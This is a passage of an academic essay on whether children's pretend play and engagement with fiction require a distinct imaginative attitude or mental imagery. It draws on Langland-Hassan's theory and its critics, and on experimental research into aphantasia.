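The idea that the other cup is full occurs only inside longer thoughts about what *would* be the case or how she should act, and she believes those longer thoughts. They don't contradict her belief that both cups are empty, so her mind doesn't need to keep them separate from it. Langland-Hassan called this the "Single Attitude" theory in an earlier paper, *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*.

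Nichols and Stich also think that such "if" beliefs guide pretense, but on their model the child forms them by first putting the premise of the game into her possible world box. Langland-Hassan thinks this step is unnecessary. To work out what would happen if a wild boar ran into a lecture, a person only has to recall that boars are dangerous, that dangerous animals frighten students, that frightened people scream and that students photograph anything unusual. She can infer the answer from these beliefs without separately representing that there is a boar in the room.

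A critic could say that asking oneself "What if a boar came in?" is already a way of imagining one. Langland-Hassan replies that people also ask themselves what fifty-seven divided by ten is, and nobody thinks that takes a special attitude. The dispute is partly about words, since he is happy to call the whole process imagining. It is also about what happens in people's minds when they pretend, and his reconstruction shows only that a child could play the game this way.

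### A tea party from memory

The same idea gives Langland-Hassan his first argument that people can imagine without images. Two children, Jamie and Sophia, are playing at tea parties. Jamie pretends to set out plates while Sophia pretends to fold napkins. Most people would say that the children are imagining that they are getting ready for a party, without first asking whether either child is picturing anything. The children may well be picturing things, but they could also just use what they know about tea parties. It seems that they could tell someone what happens at one without forming an image. If that knowledge can guide their game, and whatever guides a game of pretend is imagining, then some imagining uses no images.

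Langland-Hassan considers the objection that the children must be using images after all. He replies that people also use images to work out how to climb a wall or decorate a room, so using an image doesn't turn an action into pretense. That leaves it unclear why pretending should require an image, unless all thinking and acting does. He also considers the objection that the children are only supposing that there is a party. But he counts supposing as a kind of imagining, and he doubts that anyone can tell the two apart by introspection.

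Kind can still reply that Jamie and Sophia, like the brothers with their branches, are pretending without imagining in her sense. But whoever is right about what "imagining" means, children who can play from memory without mental images can pretend without them.

The weak point in Langland-Hassan's argument is his claim that a child could recall what happens at tea parties without forming an image. He finds this plausible but gives no evidence that any child does it. People might always use images, perhaps unconscious ones, to recall such things. Whether they do is a question about human memory, and philosophers can't answer it by describing Jamie and Sophia more carefully.

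### Images inside ordinary attitudes

Langland-Hassan accepts that pretenders often picture things. He also allows for unconscious imagery, despite the stricter definition Van Leeuwen attributes to him. In the book he revises that definition, so that mental imagery is the kind of state people typically describe as image-like when they notice it, which means a particular image can go unnoticed.

He thinks images are parts of judgments, desires and decisions. Suppose Joe has ordered a couch and wonders whether it will fit through his door. He pictures a tan couch passing through a rectangular doorway. The image alone shows only *a* couch and *a* doorway, just as the words "a tan couch" don't pick out any couch in particular. Another part of Joe's thought, which isn't an image, makes it about the couch he ordered. The image and this other part together form a judgment, which is false if the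 couch gets stuck.

The same image can be part of different thoughts. Avery has only seen misleading photographs of the Arc de Triomphe, so he pictures it as silver and falsely believes that it is. Jude knows what color it is, but pictures it as silver to see how it would look painted. Their images may be exactly alike, but only Jude is imagining something in the attitude sense, and on this theory his imagining is just his judgment about how the arch *would* look. Fred, a shoe salesman invented by Kendall Walton, daydreams about mansions and fancy cars, and Langland-Hassan takes these daydreams to be desires with images in them.

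This contrasts with the idea that an image always presents its object as being there, as sight does. Langland-Hassan objects in *Imaginative Attitudes* that anyone who pictured a flying cow would then be misrepresenting her surroundings, though she isn't inclined to look up. In his view, what matters is how she uses the image. An image of her route home can be right or wrong because she relies on it to get there.

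If he is right, imagery in a pretender would not be evidence of a special imaginative attitude. A girl who pictures steam rising from her empty cup may be judging what hot tea would look like, or deciding to blow on it. Without the image, she would have less detail to work with, but she could still judge that the tea would be hot and decide to blow.

Van Leeuwen objects that this theory is "pennywise yet pound foolish", as Langland-Hassan reports in *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*. He grants that it may do without one mental attitude, but thinks this isn't worth the complications. On a *sui generis* account, the two-year-old at the tea party imagines that the cup is full. On Langland-Hassan's, she has a series of thoughts about what would be the case and how to act. But the rival accounts aren't simple either. Nichols and Stich need the conditional beliefs as well as the possible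 world box, the UpDater and the Script Elaborator.

### Imitation and learned games

On other accounts, pretending requires even less. In 2023, Carruthers and Heather Adair argued that pretend play is closer to imitation than to imagination, even if it often involves imagining. A child who stirs an empty pot, for instance, may be doing what she has seen her father do at the stove. She needs to remember the movement but not to imagine any soup. Carruthers had earlier held the opposite view. In *Human creativity*, he argued that children's pretend play and adults' creative thinking both depend on being able to generate suppositions and reason with them, and that pretend play evolved as practice for adult creativity.

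Adair and Carruthers rely on cross-cultural evidence, an analysis of what particular games require, and evidence about autism. Autistic children tend to pretend less than other children, and often have trouble working out what other people think. Nichols and Stich, like Currie and Ravenscroft, took this as a sign that a single capacity for imagining underlies both abilities. But their theories also use that capacity to explain how people reason about what might have happened, and many autistic children do this well. Peterson and Bowler found that they gave suitable answers to questions such as where the chocolate would be if Mummy hadn't made the cake. In a 1994 study by Jarrold and colleagues, autistic children prompted to pretend, for example, that a pencil was a toothbrush did so as easily as other children of the same verbal ability.

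The evidence on reasoning is mixed, but the study of prompted pretense is hard to explain if these children can't imagine. It makes more sense if they can pretend but are less inclined to. That would fit Adair and Carruthers's suggestion that the urge to pretend has something in common with the urge to imitate.

Developmental psychologists have also studied pretending as something children learn to do with others. Rakoczy (2008) argues in *Pretence as Individual and Collective Intentionality* that young children understand pretending as a non-serious, fictional form of action, and that when they pretend together they share an intention, so that pretending is something *we* are doing. He and Michael Tomasello had earlier proposed that children learn to pretend much as they learn language and other cultural practices, by imitating the people around them. Many studies have found that children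 pretend more after adults show them how. A child may learn that a block counts as a train much as she learns that touching the wall counts as being safe in tag, and she doesn't have to picture anything to follow either rule.

Langland-Hassan also treats pretending as a kind of game when he explains how children recognize it. The mother with the banana in Friedman and Leslie's example might have been confused, but he points out that adults who pretend with children give plenty of clues that a confused mother would not. They wink, use silly voices, exaggerate their gestures and stop before biting into the mud pie. This answer works less well for someone who pretends with a straight face, but two-year-olds may not recognize that kind of pretense anyway.

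The most radical proposal is the *enactive* approach, which explains the mind by how a creature interacts with its surroundings instead of by representations in its head. Enactivists say that objects give a child opportunities for action, called affordances, and that social norms shape these opportunities. To a child who has learned the game, a banana affords talking into as well as peeling. She doesn't need to represent an absent telephone, because she is responding to what is in front of her. If enactivists can explain pretending without representations, they can also explain it without mental images.

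Leslie's two cups are a problem for this view. Once the experimenter puts the green cup back on the table, both cups offer the child the same opportunities. She can tell which one is "empty" only because of what happened a moment ago, so something in her has to preserve that. An enactivist can say that watching the experimenter changed how she responds to the cup. But she also has to respond correctly to things she has never seen anyone do at a tea party, and this is hard to explain without saying that she remembers what he did and draws a conclusion from it.

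### Pterodactyls and other novelties

Imitation accounts face a similar difficulty, because children don't only repeat what they have seen. Bijvoet-van den Berg and Hoicka (2018), in *Preschoolers Understand and Generate Pretend Actions Using Object Substitution*, report that preschoolers can come up with their own pretend uses for objects. This doesn't refute Adair and Carruthers, because a child who brushes her teeth with a crayon may be copying a familiar action and supplying only the crayon. But imitation doesn't explain how she thought of using the crayon.

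Van Leeuwen's improvisers, who mounted pterodactyls in the middle of a duel, can't have been copying anyone. Langland-Hassan explains them much as Nichols and Stich could, by saying that they added a new premise. One of them wanted a laugh and asked himself what it would be like to duel on a pterodactyl. He could then go back to using his ordinary beliefs that riding is bumpy, that flying animals go up and down, and that people get nervous at great heights. Similarly, a child bored with her tea party can decide that a tornado is coming, and then act on what she knows about tornadoes.

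This doesn't explain why the man thought of *pterodactyls*. Langland-Hassan says the answer must lie in details of his psychology, such as what he finds funny or whether someone had just mentioned dinosaurs. The other theories don't explain this either. If the man had a mental image of a pterodactyl, one could still ask why he pictured that and not a giraffe. Once he has had the idea, his beliefs can explain most of what he does with it. Imitation alone can't explain this, so it is a more plausible account of a toddler stirring a pot than of two comedians jousting in the air.

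### Getting carried away

Velleman worried that a child who merely acted on her beliefs about elephants would be too detached from the game. Children at play shriek, hide and sometimes cry, which doesn't sound like someone consulting what she knows about elephants. Langland-Hassan replies that people act on their beliefs without noticing, as they do when they drive to work, and don't need to consult them. He discusses the feelings involved mainly in connection with fiction, where the same difficulty arises.

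According to the theory in *Explaining Imagination*, someone who reads Edith Wharton's *The House of Mirth* believes that, in the novel, Lily Bart suffers, and wants it to be true in the novel that she doesn't. Gilmore objects in *Commentary by Jonathan Gilmore on Explaining Imagination* that these states could explain why a reader is unhappy with the novel, but not why she pities Lily. He also thinks that beliefs about what is true in a story would interfere with being absorbed in it by reminding the reader that someone made it up, just as looking at the brushstrokes in a painting distracts a viewer from the landscape.

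Langland-Hassan compares the reader of fiction to a baseball fan. A fan can be completely absorbed in a game while knowing that it is a game, which is what she came to see. Knowing that something is fiction also helps to explain how people react to it. When a character Langland-Hassan liked was murdered in the television series *The Wire*, he was upset, but not as horrified as he would have been by a real murder.

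Langland-Hassan then argues that *sui generis* accounts would have the same problem. A person can imagine that it is raining in one story and, moments later, that it is dry in another, without feeling that she has contradicted herself. He takes this to show that what she imagines also includes "in this story". If that thought spoils absorption for believers, it should spoil it for imaginers too. Gilmore grants the point for the sake of argument, but says that a belief about what happens in a story is about the story, whereas imagining it is about the events. Langland-Hassan replies that he can't see how two states with the same content could be about different things.

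Langland-Hassan is convincing about absorption. Pity is harder to explain, because a baseball fan feels sorry for real players who have really lost, and Lily Bart doesn't exist. But imagining her doesn't make her real either. Gilmore himself allows that, if Langland-Hassan's argument succeeds, imagining may be in no better or worse position than belief.

Shrieking in a game of pretend is easier to explain. A child whose father is pretending to be a bear and chasing her badly wants not to be caught, and she may shriek. Children also shriek when they play tag, which involves no imaginary bear, so wanting to get away may be enough to explain the shrieking in both games.

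### Thoughts that come from nowhere

Chasid objects more to the reduction of imagining than to the definition of pretense. In *Commentary by Alon Chasid on Explaining Imagination (with reply)*, he describes suddenly imagining that the cheesecake he has just baked will taste like a burger. He doesn't believe that it will or want it to, and he has no view on whether a cheesecake *could* taste like a burger, so it is hard to say which belief or desire this imagining might be.

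Langland-Hassan replied that people often reach a judgment without being aware of their reasoning, and that most daydreams come from a person's worries, wishes and plans. He didn't claim to have shown that completely random imaginings never occur, but he doubted that anyone could know by introspection that such a thought was a special kind of mental state. He suspected that he and Chasid might reach a stalemate.

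Chasid's 2025 paper contains a better argument. It describes someone who finds herself imagining that two dice are chatting, or that a week in Fiji is only five days long. If this were a judgment, it would be correct or mistaken, and she would have some reason for it. It would also bother her if it conflicted with her other beliefs, and she could say what she had judged. None of this seems to be true of her. She can easily say what she imagined, but if asked what she had just judged, she would have nothing to report. Chasid points out that reporting a judgment doesn't normally take introspection, since a person who judges that it will rain just says that it will rain. Langland-Hassan therefore can't answer the argument just by distrusting introspection.

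He might say that she judges only that chatting dice are *possible*. But children can imagine flying pigs while insisting that pigs couldn't possibly fly, so imagining them doesn't seem to amount to judging them possible. Chasid also doubts that such a judgment would cause any feeling. Someone who daydreams that gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer may briefly feel cheerful, but the judgment that this is possible though not actually the case would hardly cheer her.

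These examples are a serious problem for the claim that *all* imagining consists of ordinary attitudes, but a much weaker objection to Langland-Hassan's account of pretending. People pretend on purpose. Someone doesn't pretend that dice are chatting just because the idea pops into her head. She starts to pretend when she decides to give them squeaky voices, and her knowledge of how people chat can guide her from there. So Chasid could be right that imagining is an attitude of its own, and Langland-Hassan could also be right that pretending doesn't require it.

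Chasid also argues that someone rereading *The Lord of the Rings* knows that the wizard Saruman is evil but can still imagine him as good in the early chapters, so her imagining can't be a belief about what is true in the story. Langland-Hassan suggested in reply that it might be a belief about what the story *presents* as true at that point, though he wondered whether anyone who has seen *The Shining* can watch it again and still respond to Jack Nicholson's character as a normal family man. Chasid rejects the suggestion because he doesn't think a belief about how a story presents things could explain why people feel frightened when they know the danger isn't real even in the story.

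None of Chasid's arguments for a separate attitude depends on imagery. He accepts Langland-Hassan's account of mental images for the sake of argument, and he notes that no image could capture the thought that a week in Fiji is five days long.

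## What do people with aphantasia lack?

Langland-Hassan claims that children could play at tea parties without mental images. This depends on whether anyone can recall what happens at a tea party without using images. People with aphantasia seem to be the right people to study, since they report having no mental images but remember, plan and reason much as others do. But studying them would not settle the question if they had images they weren't aware of, or if they lacked only some kinds of imagery.

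### Who counts as having aphantasia

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the vividness questionnaire, whose sixteen ratings add up to a score from 16 (no image on any item) to 80. They disagree about how low the score has to be. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, lists studies that set the upper limit at 23, 25, 30 or 32. A person can score 32 by reporting no image for half the items and a moderately clear one for the other half, so the highest limit includes people who can picture some things.

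Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, put the frequency of aphantasia at 3 to 5 percent, but most of the people they count have faint images. Only about 0.7 percent of the population report no visual images at all. Even among people with the lowest possible score, 30 percent told Zeman and colleagues in a 2020 survey that they had occasional "brief flashes" of imagery, and nearly 10 percent were unsure. Many people with aphantasia also report visual dreams, so researchers usually define the condition as a lack of deliberate visual imagery while awake.

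The questionnaire covers only vision. Phillips considers himself aphantasic but has a perfectly good "mind's ear". Monzel and colleagues report that only 10 percent of people with aphantasia lack visual imagery alone. A 2024 analysis by Alexei Dawes and colleagues, which Phillips cites, put this group at about 30 percent. In that analysis, about 24 percent had no imagery in any of the senses, and the rest had other combinations, such as no imagery except for sounds. On either estimate, a low score on a visual questionnaire is weak evidence of whether someone can hear a tune in her head.

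### Doing well at tasks that seem to need images

Galton was amazed that scientists who told him they had no mental images could describe what they had seen in lifelike detail. Modern researchers have found the same mismatch in the laboratory. In a 2022 study that Phillips describes, Pounder and colleagues gave people three tasks:

- They watched white boxes on a screen change colour one after another, then tapped the boxes in the same order.
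- They decided whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape from different angles.
- They worked out in their heads the fewest moves needed to rearrange three coloured balls.

Most people say they do such tasks in their mind's eye, by drawing lines between the boxes, turning the shape and moving the balls. People with aphantasia did about as well as everyone else. They were somewhat slower on the harder ball problems, and those with the lowest possible vividness score were slower at rotating shapes.

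The simplest explanation is that people with aphantasia have ordinary images but describe them differently. *The Visualizer's Fallacy* (Scholz 2024) argues instead that they do the tasks without visual images. Nanay suggests that at least some have unconscious images. Phillips thinks that most have spatial imagery, which represents layout, position and movement, but can't imagine colour, brightness or visual detail. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a person with aphantasia tries to imagine something.

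| Explanation | Effect of imagined colour or brightness on the eyes and on vision | Activity in the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, described differently | Normal | Much like the activity in seeing |
| No images, other strategies | None | Nothing that resembles seeing |
| Unconscious images | Some, unless only conscious images have an effect | Much like the activity in seeing |
| Spatial imagery only | None | Perhaps some for position or tilt, but none for colour |

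Different explanations could also be right for different people. Phillips compares "aphantasia" to "agnosia", a general name for many separate problems with recognizing things, and expects people's losses of imagery to be just as varied.

### Rivalry and pupil tests

When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time rather than a blend. Psychologists call this binocular rivalry. Joel Pearson and his colleagues found that imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes people more likely to see that one, which gave them a way to measure imagery without asking people how vivid theirs is.

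In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (2022), Kay, Keogh and colleagues asked participants to imagine either green vertical stripes or red horizontal stripes for six seconds. Participants then viewed both patterns for three quarters of a second through red-green glasses, which showed one pattern to each eye, and reported which they had seen. All 18 participants with aphantasia saw the pattern they had tried to imagine on fewer than 65 percent of trials. Kay and colleagues had made this a condition of taking part, though it excluded nobody, and a score of 64 percent would still be above chance. But Keogh and Pearson had already found in 2018 that trying to imagine a pattern did not make people with aphantasia more likely to see it. The test is better at distinguishing people with imagery from people without it than at ranking people who have it. Monzel and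 colleagues report that among people with ordinary imagery, the scores don't match how vivid they say their images are.

The main experiment measured pupils, which shrink in bright light and widen in the dark. Kay and colleagues showed people bright or dark triangles on a grey screen for five seconds, waited eight seconds for any after-image to fade, and then asked them to imagine the triangles while looking at plain grey. In 42 students with ordinary imagery, the pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. In the 18 people with aphantasia, imagined brightness made no reliable difference. Eleven of the 18 showed either no difference or one in the opposite direction, compared with 4 of the 42 students. The other seven showed the same difference as most of the students, but about half the group would be expected to do so by chance if imagined brightness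 had no effect on their pupils, so the result is roughly consistent with no effect.

People with aphantasia seemed to be trying to imagine the triangles, though some critics suspected that they don't try. Their pupils widened when they had four triangles to imagine instead of one, as pupils do when people make a greater mental effort. But Kay and colleagues didn't check whether participants remembered which triangles to imagine, and the group with aphantasia was on average 16 years older than the students. Age can make pupils less responsive, though both groups responded alike to real triangles. The statistical evidence that imagined brightness had no effect was also modest: the results were about three times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

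The two tests still make it hard to believe that people with aphantasia have ordinary images and just describe them differently. It would also be odd if Phillips, who would report fairly vivid sounds on a questionnaire about hearing, understood the questions about his mind's ear but misunderstood the same questions about his mind's eye.

### Does the visual cortex form unconscious images?

Nanay can accept that people with aphantasia experience no images. Evidence for unconscious images would have to come from their behavior or brain activity, so researchers have used a method called decoding. They train a computer program to recognize the brain activity associated with each of several pictures, then test whether it can identify from new scans which picture a person has in mind.

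Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, scanned 20 people with strong imagery and 20 with weak imagery. Each person saw two patches of tilted stripes and had to remember the tilt of one for ten seconds. A program reconstructed the remembered tilt from activity in early visual areas equally well in the two groups. In both groups, the people whose tilts it reconstructed most accurately also remembered them most precisely.

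This evidence for unconscious imagery is weaker than it looks, because only five of the weak imagers scored below 32 on the vividness questionnaire, and participants could remember the tilt however they liked. Weber and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex can hold a memory without conscious imagery, but they don't claim that the memory is itself an image.

Giulia Cabbai and colleagues looked for mental images that arise without effort. They scanned people listening to sounds such as a dog barking, according to Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*. A program could tell from the visual cortex what people were hearing, whether or not they had aphantasia. But when the researchers asked them to visualize the source of the sound, the program could no longer do this for people with aphantasia. Trying to form an image may have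 interfered with a process that happens automatically.

Shuai Chang and colleagues got a different result in 2025 when they studied 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery. This time the program could identify which coloured stripes the people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, as Matson reports in *Mind blindness decoded* (2025). Pearson, who worked on the study, compares their brains to a computer that does the calculation but never shows the result on a screen.

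But the activity did not resemble the activity of seeing. A program trained while people looked at the stripes could also recognize which stripes they imagined if they had ordinary imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. Meng, Chang and colleagues also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that the signals were on the same side of the brain as the imagined stripes, whereas each half of the visual cortex normally responds to the opposite side of what a person sees.

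In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue that activity this unlike perception isn't imagery. Monzel and colleagues think unconscious imagery would need to occur in the right sensory area, differ for an apple and a banana, resemble the activity of seeing the same thing, and have the same effects on behaviour as conscious imagery. Chang's results meet the conditions about location and content but not resemblance, and the rivalry tests suggest that the effects on behaviour are missing too.

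Nanay's own definition is less demanding and requires only a perceptual representation that sensory input doesn't directly trigger. On this definition, Chang and colleagues may have found mental imagery. Blomkvist points out in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* that this would undermine the reason for believing in unconscious imagery. Unconscious images are supposed to explain how someone with aphantasia remembers the tilt of some stripes, because they represent the stripes much as seeing does. If the activity represents something else, or represents the stripes in another format, the explanation fails. Blomkvist thinks the question is still open and that one study can't refute the theory.

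The reply to Chang is convincing about what the study found, but it doesn't rule out unconscious images that arise spontaneously, such as those Cabbai and colleagues may have detected. The evidence for those images is also uncertain, because decodable activity in a visual area may represent something other than how a thing looks. Phillips cites an experiment in which researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex what kind of sound blindfolded people were hearing.

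In *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, Purkart, Delem and colleagues tested 151 people without telling them to imagine anything, so any unconscious images could be detected only through their effects on another task. Aphantasia Network's *Unconscious Imagery in Aphantasia* describes the result as evidence that people with aphantasia don't form images at all, rather than forming images they can't access.

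Studies of connections in the brain give some support to the opposite view. Jianghao Liu and colleagues found that in people with aphantasia, a region involved in visual imagery has weaker connections with frontal regions. Liu suggests that the visual cortex contains "subliminal" representations, which become conscious images only when other regions combine and strengthen them. This would explain how a person could have visual information without experiencing an image. But Liu is also one of the three researchers who deny that the activity found so far is unconscious imagery, so the weaker connections evidently don't establish what the visual cortex contains.

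Nanay also has to explain why unconscious images wouldn't affect rivalry. He suggests that the images people with aphantasia form voluntarily don't have the usual effect. Phillips objects that voluntary images do have this effect in everyone else, and that Nanay gives no independent reason to expect an exception.

### The visualizer's fallacy

Scholz thinks researchers looked for hidden images because of a mistake he calls the *visualizer's fallacy*. Someone who counts the windows in her house by picturing every room may conclude that nobody could count them any other way. But one person with aphantasia reported flying through the house, in a manner of speaking, and checking each room for the "idea" of a window.

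People with aphantasia seem to use strategies other than imagery in some tasks. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but Keogh and colleagues found no such advantage in people with aphantasia, who may have remembered the slant as something like "two o'clock". MX, a man who lost his mental imagery after a heart procedure, did worse at remembering positions in a grid when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, but not when he had to tap out a pattern. Most people show the reverse. MX was probably using words to remember the positions, which is harder to do while talking.

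Putting things into words is less likely to explain some other results. Knight and colleagues showed people a patch of tilted stripes for only a quarter of a second, then covered it with another pattern to give them as little time as possible to name the tilt. They tested memory after nine seconds, and on half the trials people had to remember a series of dots in the meantime. People with the lowest possible vividness score did as well as everyone else. When MX rotated letters in his mind, his brain also produced the electrical signal that normally accompanies mental rotation.

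Scholz suggests that people with aphantasia use spatial imagery, imagined movement and a sense of their own bodies, as well as words. The visualizer's fallacy is to infer that a task needs images from the fact that one has images while doing it. A father who pictures the tea as he sips from an empty cup would commit this fallacy if he concluded that his daughter must picture it too. But his conclusion could still be true, so exposing the fallacy doesn't show that she can pretend without images.

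### Imagery without colour or light

Phillips uses studies of brain damage to separate visual-object imagery from spatial imagery. One patient could rotate shapes in his mind and scan imagined maps normally, but did very badly when asked about the colours of things or the tails of animals. Other patients had the opposite problem. People blind from birth, who presumably have no visual images, show the usual effects in mental rotation.

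This would explain why people with aphantasia do well at Pounder and colleagues' tasks. They could imagine where the boxes are, or imagine turning the shape with their hands, without picturing how any of it looks. It would also explain the rivalry and pupil results, because those tests depend on imagining colour or brightness. On a questionnaire that asks separately about spatial imagery, people with aphantasia rate theirs as highly as other people do. They may not mention it on the standard questionnaire because they don't count something without colour or light as an image.

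This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others do, but the rivalry test is an awkward exception. The patterns in that test differed in tilt as well as colour. If people with aphantasia can imagine vertical stripes, we might expect those stripes to win more often, even if they are imagined without colour. Phillips could say that an abstract sense of tilt doesn't affect the early stage of vision where the two patterns compete. But he also treats Weber and colleagues' success in reading remembered tilts from early visual areas as evidence of image-like representations, so he would have to explain why these representations help with memory but not with rivalry.

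Phillips's category of spatial imagery is also very broad. It includes imagining a location without using any particular sense, imagining the feel of a shape, imagining a movement of the hand, and visual images too sketchy for the questionnaire to detect. Scholz counts some of these as alternatives to imagery, while Phillips counts them all as imagery. Their disagreement is therefore partly about words, but it matters for the claim that imagining needs imagery. Kind counts an imagined pain as an image, so she could presumably count the imagined feel of tipping a teapot as one too. If she does, someone who uses that feeling to help them pretend isn't a counterexample to her view.

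### A problem with memory, or with an attitude

Other researchers look for the problem outside the image itself. Blomkvist proposed in 2023 that aphantasia is a malfunction in retrieving memories of particular events. As Monzel and colleagues explain the theory, people normally retrieve the sensory details of past events and send them to sensory areas such as the visual and auditory cortex. They can also recombine these details to imagine something new. People recall facts, such as the capital of France, through a separate process that aphantasia leaves intact.

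The theory can explain why many people with aphantasia lack imagery in several senses, since one fault in retrieval could affect them all. It would also support Langland-Hassan's view, because a child's general knowledge of tea parties would be factual and wouldn't depend on reliving any of them. The main uncertainty is whether people with aphantasia remember less about past events or are just more reluctant to report details they are unsure of.

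Arcangeli treats imagery as a kind of content and sensory imagining as an attitude, and thinks most people with aphantasia have the content but lack the attitude. On this view, someone with aphantasia who rotates a shape in her mind uses the content of an image without imagining the shape in a perception-like way. Phillips replies that if she uses the content through some other attitude, Arcangeli needs to say how that attitude differs from sensory imagining. If her brain uses the content without her taking any attitude to it, the account is hard to distinguish from one on which she has unconscious imagery.

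On this account, a person without the perception-like attitude could still pretend, because she could have the belief-like one and so imagine that there is tea in the cup. But her pretending wouldn't be evidence that people can imagine without imagery, because she would still have imagery.

### What would count as thought without imagery

A low score on the vividness questionnaire is not enough to show that someone lacks all mental imagery. Researchers would also have to ask about the other senses, imagined movement, spatial layout and occasional flashes of imagery. People who report no imagery in any sense are especially useful to study, because defenders of the older view that imagining requires imagery can't reply that these people imagine with the sound of words in their heads.

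Even these people may have spatial imagery, which questionnaires about the senses can miss. In a survey of 434 people that Phillips cites, 3.1 percent lacked visual-object imagery and 3.5 percent lacked spatial imagery, but only one person lacked both. Such a person would be a much better test of whether pretending requires imagery than someone who lacks only visual-object imagery.

Cabbai's results suggest that the visual cortex may behave differently when someone tries to form an image than when she simply listens. A failed attempt to picture a teapot therefore doesn't show what happens when the same person imagines that the teapot is full. Researchers would need to test her while she imagines this, using a task that shows she is keeping track of the tea.

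How much more evidence is needed depends on what imagery means. Kind ties it to experience, so careful reports backed by binocular rivalry and pupil tests would be strong evidence against her view. Nanay allows unconscious imagery, so testing his view would also require looking for perception-like brain activity in every relevant sense. Failing to find such activity in a small study would still be weak evidence that it is absent.

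Phillips notes that almost no studies separate people who lack only visual imagery from people who lack imagery of any kind. The second group could best show whether anyone thinks without images, but studies usually average their results with those of people who can hear a tune in their heads.

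## Do people without imagery pretend and follow fiction?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether people with aphantasia can pretend, though researchers have tested their memory, their ability to rotate shapes mentally and their reactions to frightening stories. The direct evidence comes from adults who have described their own acting, role-playing games or play with their children. These reports would be weak evidence for most purposes, but one genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that nobody can pretend without mental images.

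### Games, acting and imaginary companions

In a role-playing game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, each player speaks for a character, and a game master describes the setting and plays everybody else. Some groups lay out maps and figures on the table, while others rely on spoken description, which players call "theatre of the mind". This second style might be especially hard for people without mental imagery, because there is nothing to look at.

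One game master with aphantasia, writing in the online discussion *Aphantasia and Role Playing Games*, can't play without a map, even if it is only dots on graph paper, and concentrates on rules and challenges more than on emotion. Another contributor to the discussion prefers to play without one, finding it too taxing to draw a scene while running the game, and works from "a sort of list" instead. A game designer, writing in the blog post *I have aphantasia*, also often prefers theatre of the mind and says that aphantasia affects their games "hardly at all".

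The first game master is a slightly awkward case for Phillips, who thinks that most people with aphantasia can still imagine where things are. Dots show where things are but not what they look like. This person may be one of the few who can't imagine positions, or may have trouble remembering them. The second game master's list resembles Langland-Hassan's account of children who play at tea parties using what they know about them. But the game master describes only how the game seems to them, and unnoticed images could still help produce the list.

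In *Acting with Aphantasia*, Koh (2021) reports more trouble. Koh, who performs in musical theatre, has no visual images, inner monologue, or imagined touch, smell or taste, and asks how other actors cope with techniques such as emotional recall, which draws on an actor's own remembered feelings, and the "Magic If", in which actors ask what they would do in the character's situation. If Langland-Hassan is right that people can answer such questions from their ordinary beliefs, it is a little surprising that the Magic If should be hard. But a drama teacher may want students to feel the situation as well as answer the question, and an actor who struggles with a part is still pretending.

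Mary Wathen, a solicitor with aphantasia, told researchers that she struggles to immerse herself fully in role-play with her children, according to Neuroscience News. Her complaint about immersion suggests that she, too, can take part in pretending.

These reports make it likely that some adults without conscious visual images can pretend. But no binocular rivalry or pupil tests confirmed that these people lack images. People who write about aphantasia online may also not be typical, so we can't tell from these reports how common Wathen's difficulty is.

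*Behind a dark curtain* (Digard, Schul and Zeman, 2026) analyses a larger collection of personal accounts, written by 52 people with aphantasia in unprompted emails and in answers to open questions. Memory, therapy and education came up often, but pretend play was not among the themes. Nobody had asked about it, so its absence doesn't show that the respondents had found pretending easy.

They also found that most respondents had assumed "picturing" something was a figure of speech, one of them for more than forty years. If children without imagery couldn't pretend, they would have stood out at nursery long before anyone asked whether they could picture things, because parents and doctors look out for missing pretend play as a possible early sign of autism. It is therefore hard to believe that most people with aphantasia never pretended as children. Perhaps some of them had images at the age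 of three and lost them later, but Digard and colleagues describe aphantasia as usually present from birth.

Research on imaginary companions gives only indirect evidence. In *Imaginary Companions in Childhood*, Firth, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2015) tested 60 adults, 20 of whom remembered having had one. Those 20 did better at constructing imagined scenes and rated themselves as more imaginative. A talent for inventing scenes may make a child more likely to invent a friend. But the study had no group with aphantasia, so it can't show whether a child without imagery could have an imaginary companion.

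Pretending would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could ask adults who report no imagery in any of the senses to act out the kinds of scenes that Nichols and Stich gave their students, and check whether these adults invent things as freely as other people do.

### Reading a story without pictures

The evidence on fiction is better. Speed, Eekhof and Mak (2024), in *The role of visual imagery in story reading*, compared 47 people with aphantasia with 51 matched controls. Everyone read the same short story online. Dolan (2024), in *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery*, identifies it as Peter Orner's "My Dead", a third-person story that the researchers chose for its descriptive content. Participants then answered questions about the plot, how much they liked the story and how absorbed they were in it.

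The readers with aphantasia were less interested, absorbed and emotionally engaged in the story than the controls, and they had less sympathy for the characters. Dolan adds that they paid less attention to the scenery and to what the characters did. But they liked the story as much as the controls did and remembered it just as well. The groups also read similar numbers of books a year and preferred similar genres. Speed says in a statement from Radboud University that people who can't picture red still understand the word.

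*The Role of Visual Imagery in Story Reading*, by Mak, Speed and Eekhof, found that readers with aphantasia were less absorbed in stories on average, but some of them could still have been completely absorbed. An earlier summary of the study therefore goes too far in calling imagery "critical" to absorption. The researchers also recruited through online communities, including ones for people with aphantasia. Someone who has read many posts there about missing out on the mental images other people have may expect to be less absorbed and answer accordingly.

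The participants with aphantasia also reported getting more stories from television, films and video games than the controls. Speed and colleagues suggest that these participants may be making up for their lack of mental images. If so, they should be as engaged as anyone else when the pictures are on a screen.

In *Seeing Is Feeling*, Abdelrahman, Melcher and Ripollés (2025) gave 25 people with aphantasia and 25 controls emotionally charged story excerpts, some as audio and some as video. Both groups rated video as more engaging. The people with aphantasia reported less emotional engagement than the controls but similar cognitive engagement. This fits Speed and colleagues' finding that people with aphantasia follow a story normally but feel less involved in it.

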